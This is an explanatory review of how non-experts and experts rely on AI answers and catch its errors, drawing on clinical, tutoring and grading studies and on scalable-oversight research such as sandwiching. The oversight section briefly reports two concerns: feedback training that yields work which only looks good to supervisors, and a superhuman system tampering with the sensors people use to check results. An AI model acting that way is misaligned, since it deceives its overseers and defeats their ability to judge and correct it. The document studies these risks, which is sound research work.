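# The verification gap: non-expert reliance on AI and the aids that help people check its answers

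## What the verification gap is and how it is measured

The verification gap is the difference between how much a person relies on answers from artificial intelligence (AI) and how well they can tell which answers are wrong. It affects anyone who asks a chatbot about medicine, law or money without knowing much about the subject. It also affects the companies that build AI systems, because they train and test these systems partly on human judgements of the answers.

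*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 case in which lawyers filed a court brief citing six decisions that did not exist. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had invented all six, and the lawyers had not noticed. With a little more care they would have caught the error, because lawyers know where to look up a decision and checking any one of the six would have exposed it. The same care would not have been enough for a client without legal training who had asked the chatbot directly. If the client had received two briefs, one with real precedents and one with invented ones, both would have had plausible case names and confident summaries. The client may not know where to find the decisions and, having found one, would struggle to tell whether it supports the argument.

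### Reliance, trust and expertise

A non-expert, or novice, is someone without working knowledge of the field a question belongs to, even if they are skilled in other fields. For example, a surgeon with a question about inheritance tax is a novice.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an AI's answer, whereas trust is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) notes that people can have either without the other. A customer may distrust a bank's adviser but still follow the advice because it seems the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but turn down one particular recommendation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's answers to a questionnaire about relying on an AI system and their tendency to follow its advice. Self-reported reliance therefore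 accounted for only about 18% of the variation in what people did. Surveys in which novices say they trust AI more than experts do are thus only weak evidence that novices act on it more.

Over-reliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. Ibrahim and colleagues define over-reliance more broadly to include handing over a decision that a person should have kept. The narrow definition is useful because an experimenter who knows the right answers can count the cases. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI answers on which the person still reaches the right verdict.

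A person who over-relies on AI isn't necessarily being foolish. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can identify, from random errors, which have none. If all of an AI's errors were random, and the AI were right more often than its user, the user would do best to accept every answer, even though their catch rate would then be zero.

Real and perceived expertise can also differ. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone with many true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. He contrasts this with a reputation for expertise, which other people may grant by mistake. Here, perceived expertise means how expert people believe themselves to be. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, earlier work suggests that reliance depends on how likely a person thinks the AI is to be right, how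 likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. Real competence is not among these factors, but it matters later, when the person checks the AI's answer for errors. Perceived expertise should therefore mainly affect how often someone uses AI, and real expertise should mainly affect how many of its errors they catch. Someone who overrates their own knowledge might use AI sparingly and still miss most of its mistakes.

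### How many errors get through

Let e be the AI's error rate, r the share of tasks on which a person uses AI, and d that person's catch rate. The person then lets through e × r × (1 − d) errors per task. In a population where r and d vary from person to person:

uncaught errors per task = e × average of r(1 − d)

= e × [average r × average (1 − d) + covariance of r and (1 − d)]

The covariance is positive if the heaviest users of AI are also the people who miss most of its errors.

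Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI is wrong 10% of the time. Novices use it on 80% of their tasks and catch 20% of its errors, while experts use it on 40% and catch 60%. Novices then let through 6.4 errors per 100 tasks (0.10 × 0.80 × 0.80), and experts let through 1.6 (0.10 × 0.40 × 0.40). Novices let through four times as many because they use the AI twice as often and miss twice as large a share of its errors.

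With equal numbers of novices and experts, the average person uses AI on 60% of tasks and misses 60% of its errors. If use and checking were unrelated, that would give 3.6 uncaught errors per 100 tasks. The actual figure is 4.0, the average of 6.4 for novices and 1.6 for experts. The extra 0.4 comes from the covariance between AI use and missed errors. If experts were the heavy users instead and catch rates stayed the same, the figure would drop to 3.2.

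The covariance term represents the claim that people rely on AI most where they know least. In this example it makes up only a tenth of the total, and the rest comes from people using AI a lot and missing many of its errors. The proportions depend on the inputs, but a strong link between ignorance and use does not by itself show that there are many extra errors. The formula also applies to a single person across different fields, since the surgeon is an expert in some and a novice in others.

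The formula uses the same e for everyone, although novices may well ask easier questions. If the AI erred on 2.5% of the novices' questions and 10% of the experts', both groups would let through 1.6 errors per 100 tasks. The formula also leaves out how many errors people would have made without AI. A novice who lets through 6.4 AI errors per 100 tasks might have made 30 errors alone.

Accident reports do not provide enough information to estimate r or d. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms, and used three language models to label whether each one involved over-reliance. Incidents labeled as over-reliance made up a sustained share of the total between 2015 and 2025. However, errors that nobody noticed go unreported, and few people report errors they caught in time. Measuring a catch rate requires a setting where somebody knows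 all the right answers.

### Measures that come in pairs

A user who rejected every AI answer would have a perfect catch rate but would get no benefit from the right answers. Researchers therefore report two numbers, one for when the AI is right and one for when it is wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues base their pair on a two-step procedure. The participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. The first answer is there because someone who ends up agreeing with a correct AI may have known the answer all along. Since the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, there are eight possible combinations. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell from those whom the participant relied on. The remaining four yield two ratios:

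- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

A perfect user would score 100% on both. Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI adviser was 86% accurate in general, but the experimenters picked the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Among participants who saw only the AI's verdict, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%.

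Schemmer and colleagues read the 71.9% RSR as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong. That seems too generous, because participants kept their first answer almost as often when it was wrong (70.4%, given the RAIR of 29.6%) as when it was right (71.9%). Stubbornness would produce the same pattern, so a high RSR should be interpreted together with the RAIR. A second group also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI. This group kept wrong first answers 61.1% of the time and right ones 69.5% of the time, which suggests some discernment, though not much. The rise in RAIR had a p-value of 0.05, right at the usual threshold.

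Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found better judgement in a more knowledgeable group. In their study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions from their field, first on their own and then again after seeing an AI assistant's answer and its sources. RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%, so the physicians gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones.

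The physicians' RSR of 64.6% is higher than the share of the assistant's errors they caught, because RSR leaves out every case in which the person was wrong from the start. We can calculate from Chanda and colleagues' counts that the assistant was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 48 of those, the physician started with the right answer, and kept it 31 times. In the other 44, the physician also started with a wrong answer and never reached the right one. The catch rate was therefore 31 out of 92, or about 34%.

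The difference would be larger for novices, because RSR measures whether people hold on to knowledge they already have, and novices usually lack that knowledge. A novice who knows the answer to one in ten of the questions that the AI gets wrong, and who never switches to the AI's answer on those, would have an RSR of 100% but a catch rate of 10%.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) uses two simpler measures that avoid this problem. q1 is human accuracy on the questions that the model gets right, and q0 is human accuracy on the questions that it gets wrong. q0 is the catch rate when people see that model's answer and must give one of their own. The table gives all four measures for the physicians, with q1 and q0 again calculated from the published counts.

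| Measure | Cases it covers | Result in Chanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | Physician wrong at first, assistant right (171) | 64.3% took the advice |
| RSR | Physician right at first, assistant wrong (48) | 64.6% kept their answer |
| q1 | Assistant right (644) | 73.4% correct alone, 89.6% with the assistant |
| q0 | Assistant wrong (92) | 52.2% correct alone, 33.7% with the assistant |

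With the assistant, the physicians' average accuracy over the same 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but they became much less accurate on the questions where the assistant was wrong. The rise in average accuracy therefore doesn't show that the assistant made them better judges.

Average accuracy equals (1 − e) × q1 + e × q0, so q0 affects the average less as the AI's error rate, e, falls. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time and a new aid cuts the catch rate, q0, from 60% to 20%, average accuracy falls by 2 points. A 3-point rise in q1 would more than offset that, so the aid's designers could report an improvement.

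Shi and colleagues observed this pattern on a larger scale. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe actions by AI agents. In one of their aids, a model split each task into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The majority answer of three people was correct 62.5% of the time without the aid and 64.5% with it. On questions the model got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, while on questions it got right, accuracy rose by 11.5 points. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions observationally, so the aid may not have caused the whole difference. They also scored people against answers the model gave separately, which may differ from the suggestions people saw.

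In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not appear to help people catch errors. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

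### Novices as stand-ins for future supervisors

Developers commonly train language models by having people compare or rate answers, then adjusting the model towards the answers that score well. The person who decides whether an answer is right is called the judge. If the judge cannot see an error, training may reward it. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker supervisors judge and correct AI systems more capable than themselves. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes the problem as giving useful feedback on work you could neither do nor check yourself, such as a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment.

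Such a method is hard to test because someone has to know whether the supervisor reached the right verdict, and nobody knows that if the AI is beyond human ability.

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) proposed a way around this, called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task on which a model's ability falls between those of two groups of people. The less capable group then tries to reproduce the judgements of the more capable group, with whatever help the researcher can devise. For example, people who cannot code might try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could, or people who barely know French might supervise a model that translates into French. Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022, in which an AI assistant provided the help.

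Cotra had in mind tasks with no simple test of success, such as giving health advice. AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go better than any human, does not qualify because the rules determine who wins, so no one needs to judge the moves. Cotra also agreed with a commenter that experts must stay entirely out of the training process. Their answers are for grading the result at the end. If those answers leak into the help novices receive, the experiment no longer tests what people can do without experts.

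Novices stand in for future supervisors of AI because both have to judge answers they could not have produced. Michael argues that if a method raises non-experts to the level of experts, that is evidence that experts using the same method could reliably supervise an AI beyond their own level.

It is debatable how much sandwiching experiments tell us about supervising superhuman AI. In an experiment, an expert can mark the novice's answers. No one will be able to do this for the supervisor of a superhuman AI, so a method that had stopped working might look the same as one that still worked. Cotra acknowledged the problem and was very unsure what research would look like at that stage. Her starting assumption was that if the same tools had worked in several fields and for people at several levels of ability, there would be no particular reason for them to fail just as models went from slightly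 worse than the best humans to slightly better. That assumption is sensible for a small step but less reassuring for a large one, which sandwiching cannot test because it needs experts who can mark the answers. Waiting to see how things turn out may not help either, since Cotra notes that a strongly superhuman system could tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to observe the results. Shi and colleagues also say that their results do not establish what will happen with superhuman systems.

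Some commenters on Cotra's post doubted that researchers would solve the problem even in the sandwiching setup. One compared it to a business owner hiring a lawyer to write a contract, when the owner doesn't know the law and the lawyer doesn't know what the business wants. The commenter argued that even after people have dealt with this for centuries, an owner who also knows the law usually gets a much better contract. The same commenter expected training on human feedback to produce work that looks good to supervisors without being good. Cotra agreed that this was a major danger, but thought that trying to solve the sandwiching problem could lead to better methods.

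Experiments also differ in the kind of novice they use. Because real experts are expensive and hard to organise, many studies use a reading test instead. The "expert" has read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the "non-expert" has to answer questions about it without having read it. This non-expert could become an expert by reading the story for an hour or so, whereas a supervisor of superhuman AI might have every relevant document and plenty of time and still not follow the reasoning. Results from these hidden-text experiments therefore apply better when the AI has information its judge lacks than when it understands more than its judge.

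### How a layperson can decide whom to believe

Philosophers worked on a version of this problem long before chatbots. Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between two apparent experts who contradict each other. The layperson has no opinions in the field, or none they would rely on, and has no time to become an expert. Goldman thought the layperson could sometimes have good reasons to prefer one expert, whereas John Hardwig had earlier argued that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman listed five sources of such reasons: the arguments the experts exchange, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records.

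Some of this evidence depends on a distinction between statements whose truth a layperson can determine (exoteric) and those whose truth a layperson cannot (esoteric). An esoteric statement can become exoteric, as in Goldman's example of a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. In 2000 only a specialist could say whether the prediction was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe can check it by looking at the sky. If someone's predictions of this sort repeatedly turn out right, even people who know no astronomy have some reason to believe the next one.

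Sometimes a layperson can follow an expert's premises and see that they support the conclusion, which Goldman calls direct justification. More often the premises are too specialized for them to assess, and they can notice only that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. They may then infer that the first expert knows more and so is more likely to be right. Goldman calls this indirect justification and admits that it is delicate, because polished speakers can seem better informed than they are.

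Levy (2024) is less hopeful in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. He thinks that a well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert who is not also a skilled debater, and that using Goldman's criteria properly takes expertise that laypeople lack. For example, agreement among experts counts for more when they reached their views independently, but telling healthy deference from herd behaviour requires knowing the field well.

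Goldman puts the point about independence in terms of probability. Suppose that expert X believes a claim H, and that expert Y then agrees. The weight of their combined opinion is the product of two ratios:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

Goldman argues that if a second expert would be just as likely to agree with the first whether or not a claim were true, the second expert's agreement adds no evidence for the claim. A guru's devoted followers are the extreme case. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof of it rests on an illegitimate assumption. For AI, the value of a second opinion depends on how much the errors of different systems overlap. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of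 two leading models, one from Anthropic's Sonnet line and one from Google's Gemini line, and 0.41 between the errors of humans and models. So a user who checks one chatbot's answer by asking another learns something, but less than they would from two independent sources.

Levy observes that people can decide whom to believe in broadly two ways, by assessing the issue or by assessing the people giving testimony. The aids researchers have proposed for AI users fall into the same two groups. Some help users check the content of an answer. A quotation lets the user compare the answer with a source, and splitting a hard question into smaller ones may leave pieces that a layperson can judge. In Goldman's terms, these aids are meant to turn esoteric statements, which only experts can judge, into exoteric ones, which laypeople can judge too. Other aids give evidence about the answerer, such as whether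 a model gives the same reply when asked again, its stated confidence, and whether it declines questions it cannot answer correctly.

The same aid can help a user check an answer's content or only give them a sign of its quality, depending on how they use it. A user who opens a citation and reads it is checking content, while one who only notices that there is a citation is treating it as a sign of a careful author. Debate, in which two AIs argue against each other before a judge, can also work either way, since the judge may come to see why a claim is false or may see only that one side has run out of replies.

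Goldman's layperson chooses between experts, while someone with a single chatbot has to decide which of its answers to trust. Credentials and track records are less useful for that. They can help a person decide whether to use an AI at all, which changes r. But evidence about the answerer can raise the catch rate only if it differs from one answer to the next, because a record of being right nine times in ten doesn't show which answers are wrong.

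## Do novices accept more wrong AI advice than experts?

When researchers give the same AI advice to people with different levels of expertise, the less expert group usually accepts more of the wrong answers. It also tends to accept more of the right answers, so it can make fewer mistakes overall. In some of these experiments, the supposed experts were no better at the task than the novices, so superior knowledge cannot explain why those experts caught more errors.

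### Tutors and laypeople

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 47 trained tutors, along with 48 laypeople from Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Everyone first completed a training module that explained, with examples, what makes praise effective. They then read short messages in which a tutor praised a student for solving a maths problem, and judged whether the praise was effective. To qualify, it had to be specific and credit the student's effort, so "good job" alone was not enough.

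They then judged five sets of 20 messages, one set without help and four with verdicts from the language model GPT-4. In three of those four sets, the verdict came with a written explanation, highlighting or both. The experimenters arranged the messages so that the AI was right about 16 in each set and wrong about four. In three of the four errors, the AI marked good praise as bad.

Chen and colleagues report that over-reliance averaged 66.0% for tutors and 74.4% for laypeople. These averages include the set without AI, where participants had no advice to follow, so that set's figure is only how often they misjudged messages that the AI got wrong. Over the four sets with AI, over-reliance averaged 69.6% for tutors and 79.6% for laypeople, which gives catch rates of 30.4% and 20.4%.

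Better judgment of praise does not explain why the tutors caught more errors. Without AI, the tutors judged 69.6% of all messages correctly and the laypeople 71.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Their unaided accuracy was also similar on the messages that the AI got wrong, at 48.4% for the tutors and 46.4% for the laypeople. With AI, the tutors' overall accuracy rose to 71.6% and the laypeople's to 75.5%. The table shows where the remaining errors came from.

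| Errors per 100 judgements made with AI | Tutors | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong AI verdict | 13.9 | 15.9 |
| Rejected a right AI verdict | 14.5 | 8.6 |
| All errors | 28.4 | 24.5 |

The laypeople made two more errors per 100 than the tutors by following the AI, but about six fewer by overruling it. Their overall advantage depends on the AI being right 80% of the time. If both groups had kept the same habits with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time, the tutors would have made fewer errors. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 80%, higher than either group.

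Laypeople also moved further than tutors towards the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with the set without AI, wrong advice raised the error rate by 18 points among tutors and 26 among laypeople. Right advice lowered it by 7 points among tutors and 11.5 among laypeople. This suggests the laypeople were more willing to follow the AI in general, rather than especially bad at recognising its mistakes.

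Other differences between the groups could explain this. The tutors were 22 years old on average and the laypeople 39. The laypeople's larger gain in accuracy may also be due to chance, because a test of whether AI helped one group more than the other was not significant (p = 0.34). The evidence for a difference in over-reliance is stronger (p = 0.005).

What counts as a mistake in this task is also debatable. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist set the right answers, so a tutor who held a different view of good praise would count as wrongly rejecting the AI's advice. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much the choice of answer key can matter. In the study, 51 high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays from a public dataset. Judged by the dataset's labels, their accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI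 help. But a panel of one radiologist and two trainees considered 23 of the images too borderline to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, which could be due to chance.

### Doctors with more and less experience

In medicine, researchers can compare people with different amounts of training in the same task. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at such images but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. In those two cases, 28% of the radiologists got both diagnoses right and 28% got neither, compared with 17% and 42% of the other physicians. On average, radiologists therefore reached the right diagnosis about 50% of the time when the advice was wrong, and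 the other physicians about 38% of the time.

The radiologists did about 40 percentage points worse with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other physicians did about 38 points worse, so the radiologists' lead was similar whether the advice was right or wrong. That suggests that they knew more about chest X-rays, but not that they were harder to mislead.

By contrast, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) that less experienced radiologists did worse than very experienced ones when AI advice was wrong. The 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, all three experience groups gave the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong,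 inexperienced readers gave the correct grade 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%.

The experienced readers may have resisted bad advice better. Or they may have been able to grade most mammograms correctly on their own, while correct suggestions helped the beginners do as well. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because, as Diagnostic Imaging reports, it had no comparison with unaided reading. The very experienced group also had only five members, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

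In a July 2026 University of Nottingham study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. In healthy patients whom the AI wrongly flagged, readers gave the all-clear more often with AI (39%) than without it (21%). The results show that missed cancers are the more dangerous kind of AI error, but the published figures do not separate readers by experience, so they do not show who is most vulnerable to these errors.

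*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) compared readers at different levels of experience, with and without AI, though each group had only three readers. They looked for aneurysms, bulges in the blood vessels of the brain, in 20 scans, half of which contained at least one false alarm from the AI. Without AI, the least and most experienced groups did equally well on the spots the AI wrongly flagged, each rating 19 out of 30 as certainly harmless. When they could see the AI's false alarms, the most experienced group again rated 19 as certainly harmless, but the least experienced group rated only seven that way.

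The beginners also gained the most from the AI's right answers. They found 69% of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it, while the other two groups already found at least 94% without AI. The share of healthy patients the beginners correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66% with AI, but this drop could be chance because there were so few readers.

Reviews of skin cancer diagnosis show a similar trade-off. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 12 studies, found that AI assistance improved accuracy least among dermatologists and most among other clinicians. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026) reports that generalists' sensitivity rose from 64.6% to 92.5% with AI, but they raised more false alarms. Expert dermatologists' sensitivity rose only from 84.2% to 86.3%, and their false alarms did not increase.

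Many of the underlying comparisons involve few people. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025), several papers showed larger gains among less experienced readers, but many of the experience groups had only one person.

### Experts who turn down good advice

In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that professionals who regularly make forecasts gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. The tutors in the praise experiment and some doctors have shown the same pattern.

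Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents to diagnose ear disease from 100 images. Three months later, the same doctors diagnosed the images again with help from an AI that was right about 95 of them. When a doctor's first diagnosis had differed from the AI's, the professors switched to the AI's answer 65.8% of the time, the senior residents 84.0% and the junior residents 79.7%. With AI, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 89.7% among the professors and from 65.0% to 93.8% among the senior residents.

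The professors made 31 errors in their 300 AI-assisted diagnoses. The AI was wrong about five images, and three professors saw each one, so at most 15 of those diagnoses involved wrong AI advice. The professors therefore made at least 16 errors after the AI had given them the right answer. But with only three professors, one who was unusually sceptical could have produced much of the difference between the groups. The experiment is also weak evidence about who catches AI errors, because the AI made so few.

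*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can lead to esophageal cancer, found that experts were more likely than non-experts to change a correct first diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI's suggestion was correct (p = 0.042). Non-experts were more likely to use correct suggestions to fix their own mistakes.

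Doctors who express a low opinion of AI sometimes still use its advice. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by human experts, but told some that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, while the other physicians did not. Neither group's diagnoses differed significantly between the two labels.

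### Experiments where experience made little difference

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed how much AI changed the accuracy of 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Some improved and others got worse. Neither years of experience, specialising in chest radiology nor having used AI tools predicted which radiologists would benefit.

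Radiologists' unaided accuracy also failed to predict how much they benefited from AI once Yu and colleagues accounted for regression to the mean. A radiologist who happens to misread several X-rays in the unaided round will look weak, and will probably do better on the same X-rays next time even if the AI contributes nothing. Yu and colleagues therefore measured each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and their improvement on another. When they used the same cases for both, weaker radiologists falsely appeared to benefit more. This error can affect other studies that group people by their unaided scores, though studies that group people by specialty or rank are much less exposed to it.

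Experience could still affect over-reliance despite this null result, because Yu and colleagues measured the overall change in accuracy. Beginners could gain more from right advice and lose more from wrong advice, yet have the same overall change as experienced participants.

Küper and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 people working in dermatology to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from an AI that was wrong on five lesions, and could then revise their answer. Accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.3% among those with up to five years of experience, and from 64.1% to 65.2% among those with more. As with the tutors, the more experienced group was barely better at the task before seeing the advice, so the comparison is weak evidence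 about the effect of real skill.

The dermatologists rarely changed their answers, whether the AI was right or wrong. They gave up wrong answers for right advice in 10.0% of cases, and right answers for wrong advice in 14.4%. By contrast, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations. They read short written cases instead of images, so their expertise is only one possible reason for the difference.

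### Teachers and harsh grades

The largest experiment on professionals gives reason not to assume that they distrust AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers received work that deserved an 8, and others received work that deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that the grade came from a human colleague and others that it came from an AI, then asked each teacher what grade the work deserved.

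When a grade was three points too harsh, teachers' final grades were still off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought a colleague had graded the work and 1.59 if they thought an AI had. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. Goulas and colleagues put it at 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics. For lenient grades, teachers were off by 1.9 points when they thought a colleague had graded the work and 1.8 when they thought an AI had, which is not a significant difference.

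The experiment had no lay group, so it cannot show whether teachers defer to AI more or less than other people. The task also required almost no expertise, because a list beside the work showed which of the five answers were right and teachers only had to add up the marks. Some teachers still left the AI's harsh grade in place, so their training did not stop them from deferring. The experiment did not test whether that training would help them find a hidden error.

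Megalokonomou told Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing their own grade. They also rated the AI as less able than the human colleague whether the grade was harsh or lenient, though the gap was smaller when it was harsh.

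### Skill, confidence and familiarity with AI

People with real expertise seem to catch more wrong AI answers mainly because they can solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the AI's. The chest X-ray experiment fits this explanation. The aneurysm experiment suggests that experience can also make people stand by their judgement when the AI contradicts it, but that experiment had only three people in each group.

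Perceived expertise is the obvious possible explanation for why the tutors overruled the AI more often than laypeople despite being no more accurate. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors were sceptical of the AI or confident in their own expertise, but measured neither. Some medical evidence is consistent with this explanation. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* cites earlier skin cancer research in which experienced clinicians largely ignored the AI when they felt confident, while inexperienced ones more often accepted output that contradicted them. But confidence and skill tend to go together. Kim and colleagues found that more experienced readers were both surer of their ratings and more accurate. Isolating the effect of perceived expertise would require comparing equally skilled people who differ in how expert they think they are,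 and none of these experiments set out to do that.

The evidence on familiarity with AI is mixed, partly because researchers define it differently. In Yu and colleagues' study, having used AI tools before made no difference to how much people benefited. Among the Greek teachers, those who rated their own technological skills highly were more lenient towards the AI's harsh grades than towards a colleague's, while the others showed no clear difference. The same was true of younger teachers and those with postgraduate degrees. But Goulas and colleagues warn that the differences between these groups are uncertain. Confidence with technology is also a poor indicator of whether someone knows when a particular AI fails.

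Seeing an AI fail makes people more cautious. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI attempting ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on a task that paid $0.50 if it succeeded. Average bids were $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It makes sense that bids fell as failures increased, but the drop looks small. Someone who estimated the AI's success rate from the ten attempts should have valued the chance at $0.45 after one failure and $0.25 after five.

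Several of the other experiments began by building participants' trust in the AI. Participants in the tutoring and mammography experiments started with a run of correct advice, and the aneurysm readers first saw five examples of correct AI findings. They might have accepted fewer wrong answers later if they had seen an early mistake. Nobody has shown whether an early mistake would affect novices and experts equally.

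### Different errors, or more of them?

When two groups have similar skill, as the tutors and laypeople did, they differ mainly in which errors they make. The group that relies more on the AI accepts more of its wrong answers and rejects fewer of its right ones. Which group makes fewer errors overall depends on how often the AI is right.

A group that really is more skilled can do better both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced readers were slightly more accurate than the beginners when the suggestion was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. If those rates held, the experienced readers would be more accurate overall however often the AI was wrong. But a skilled group can lose this advantage by rejecting too much good advice, as the ear specialists did.

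The harm caused by each kind of error also matters. By following the AI, the beginners reading brain scans found aneurysms they would otherwise have missed, but they also recommended more follow-up scans for healthy patients. That may be worthwhile, since a missed aneurysm can kill. For the mammogram readers in the 2026 study, the AI's influence was most harmful when it failed to flag a cancer, which hurt patients who needed treatment.

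These results help explain why researchers disagree about who should get medical AI first. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study with family doctors, argued that such tools are better suited to senior or specialist clinicians, who know enough to disagree with their advice. The skin cancer meta-analysis suggested that clinicians without extensive dermatology training may benefit most. Both positions are reasonable, because giving an accurate AI to a generalist may help more patients than giving it to a specialist, but a patient whose case the AI gets wrong is usually better off with the specialist.

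## Where checking breaks down for people outside their field

People outside their field usually can't check an AI's answer by solving the problem themselves. They have to check it in some other way, which takes five steps:

1. Suspect that the answer may be wrong.
2. Know where an error could lie.
3. Run a test, such as looking up a rule or redoing a sum.
4. Read the result of the test correctly.
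5. Act on the result by rejecting or correcting the answer.

Suppose a surgeon asks a chatbot about inheritance tax, and it wrongly replies that no tax is due on a house the surgeon's mother gave away before she died. To catch the mistake and act on it, the surgeon has to doubt the reply, realise that the date of the gift could matter, look up the rule, work out how it applies to this gift, and set money aside for the tax. A tax adviser would ask about the date straight away, but the surgeon may never think of it, however careful they are with the other steps.

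The chance of catching an error this way is the product of the chances of completing each step after completing the earlier ones. With an 80% chance at every step, a person would catch 33% of errors. If their chance of knowing where to look were instead 10%, they would catch 4%, and making them suspicious of every answer would raise that only to 5%. An aid therefore helps little if it strengthens a step its users could already manage.

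People can also reach the right verdict by other routes. Someone who habitually adds up every column of figures can find an error that nobody suspected, and a user can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. The catch rate includes these cases, so a low rate doesn't show where people went wrong. To find that out, researchers have to either watch people work or change one step of the process at a time.

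### How much AI use falls outside the user's field

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of workplace ChatGPT use in which 16.8% of use involved people doing work outside their own occupation. But occupation is only a rough guide to knowledge. A heart specialist who asks about a skin condition is still working within medicine, and a manager who used to be a programmer may know what to look for in code.

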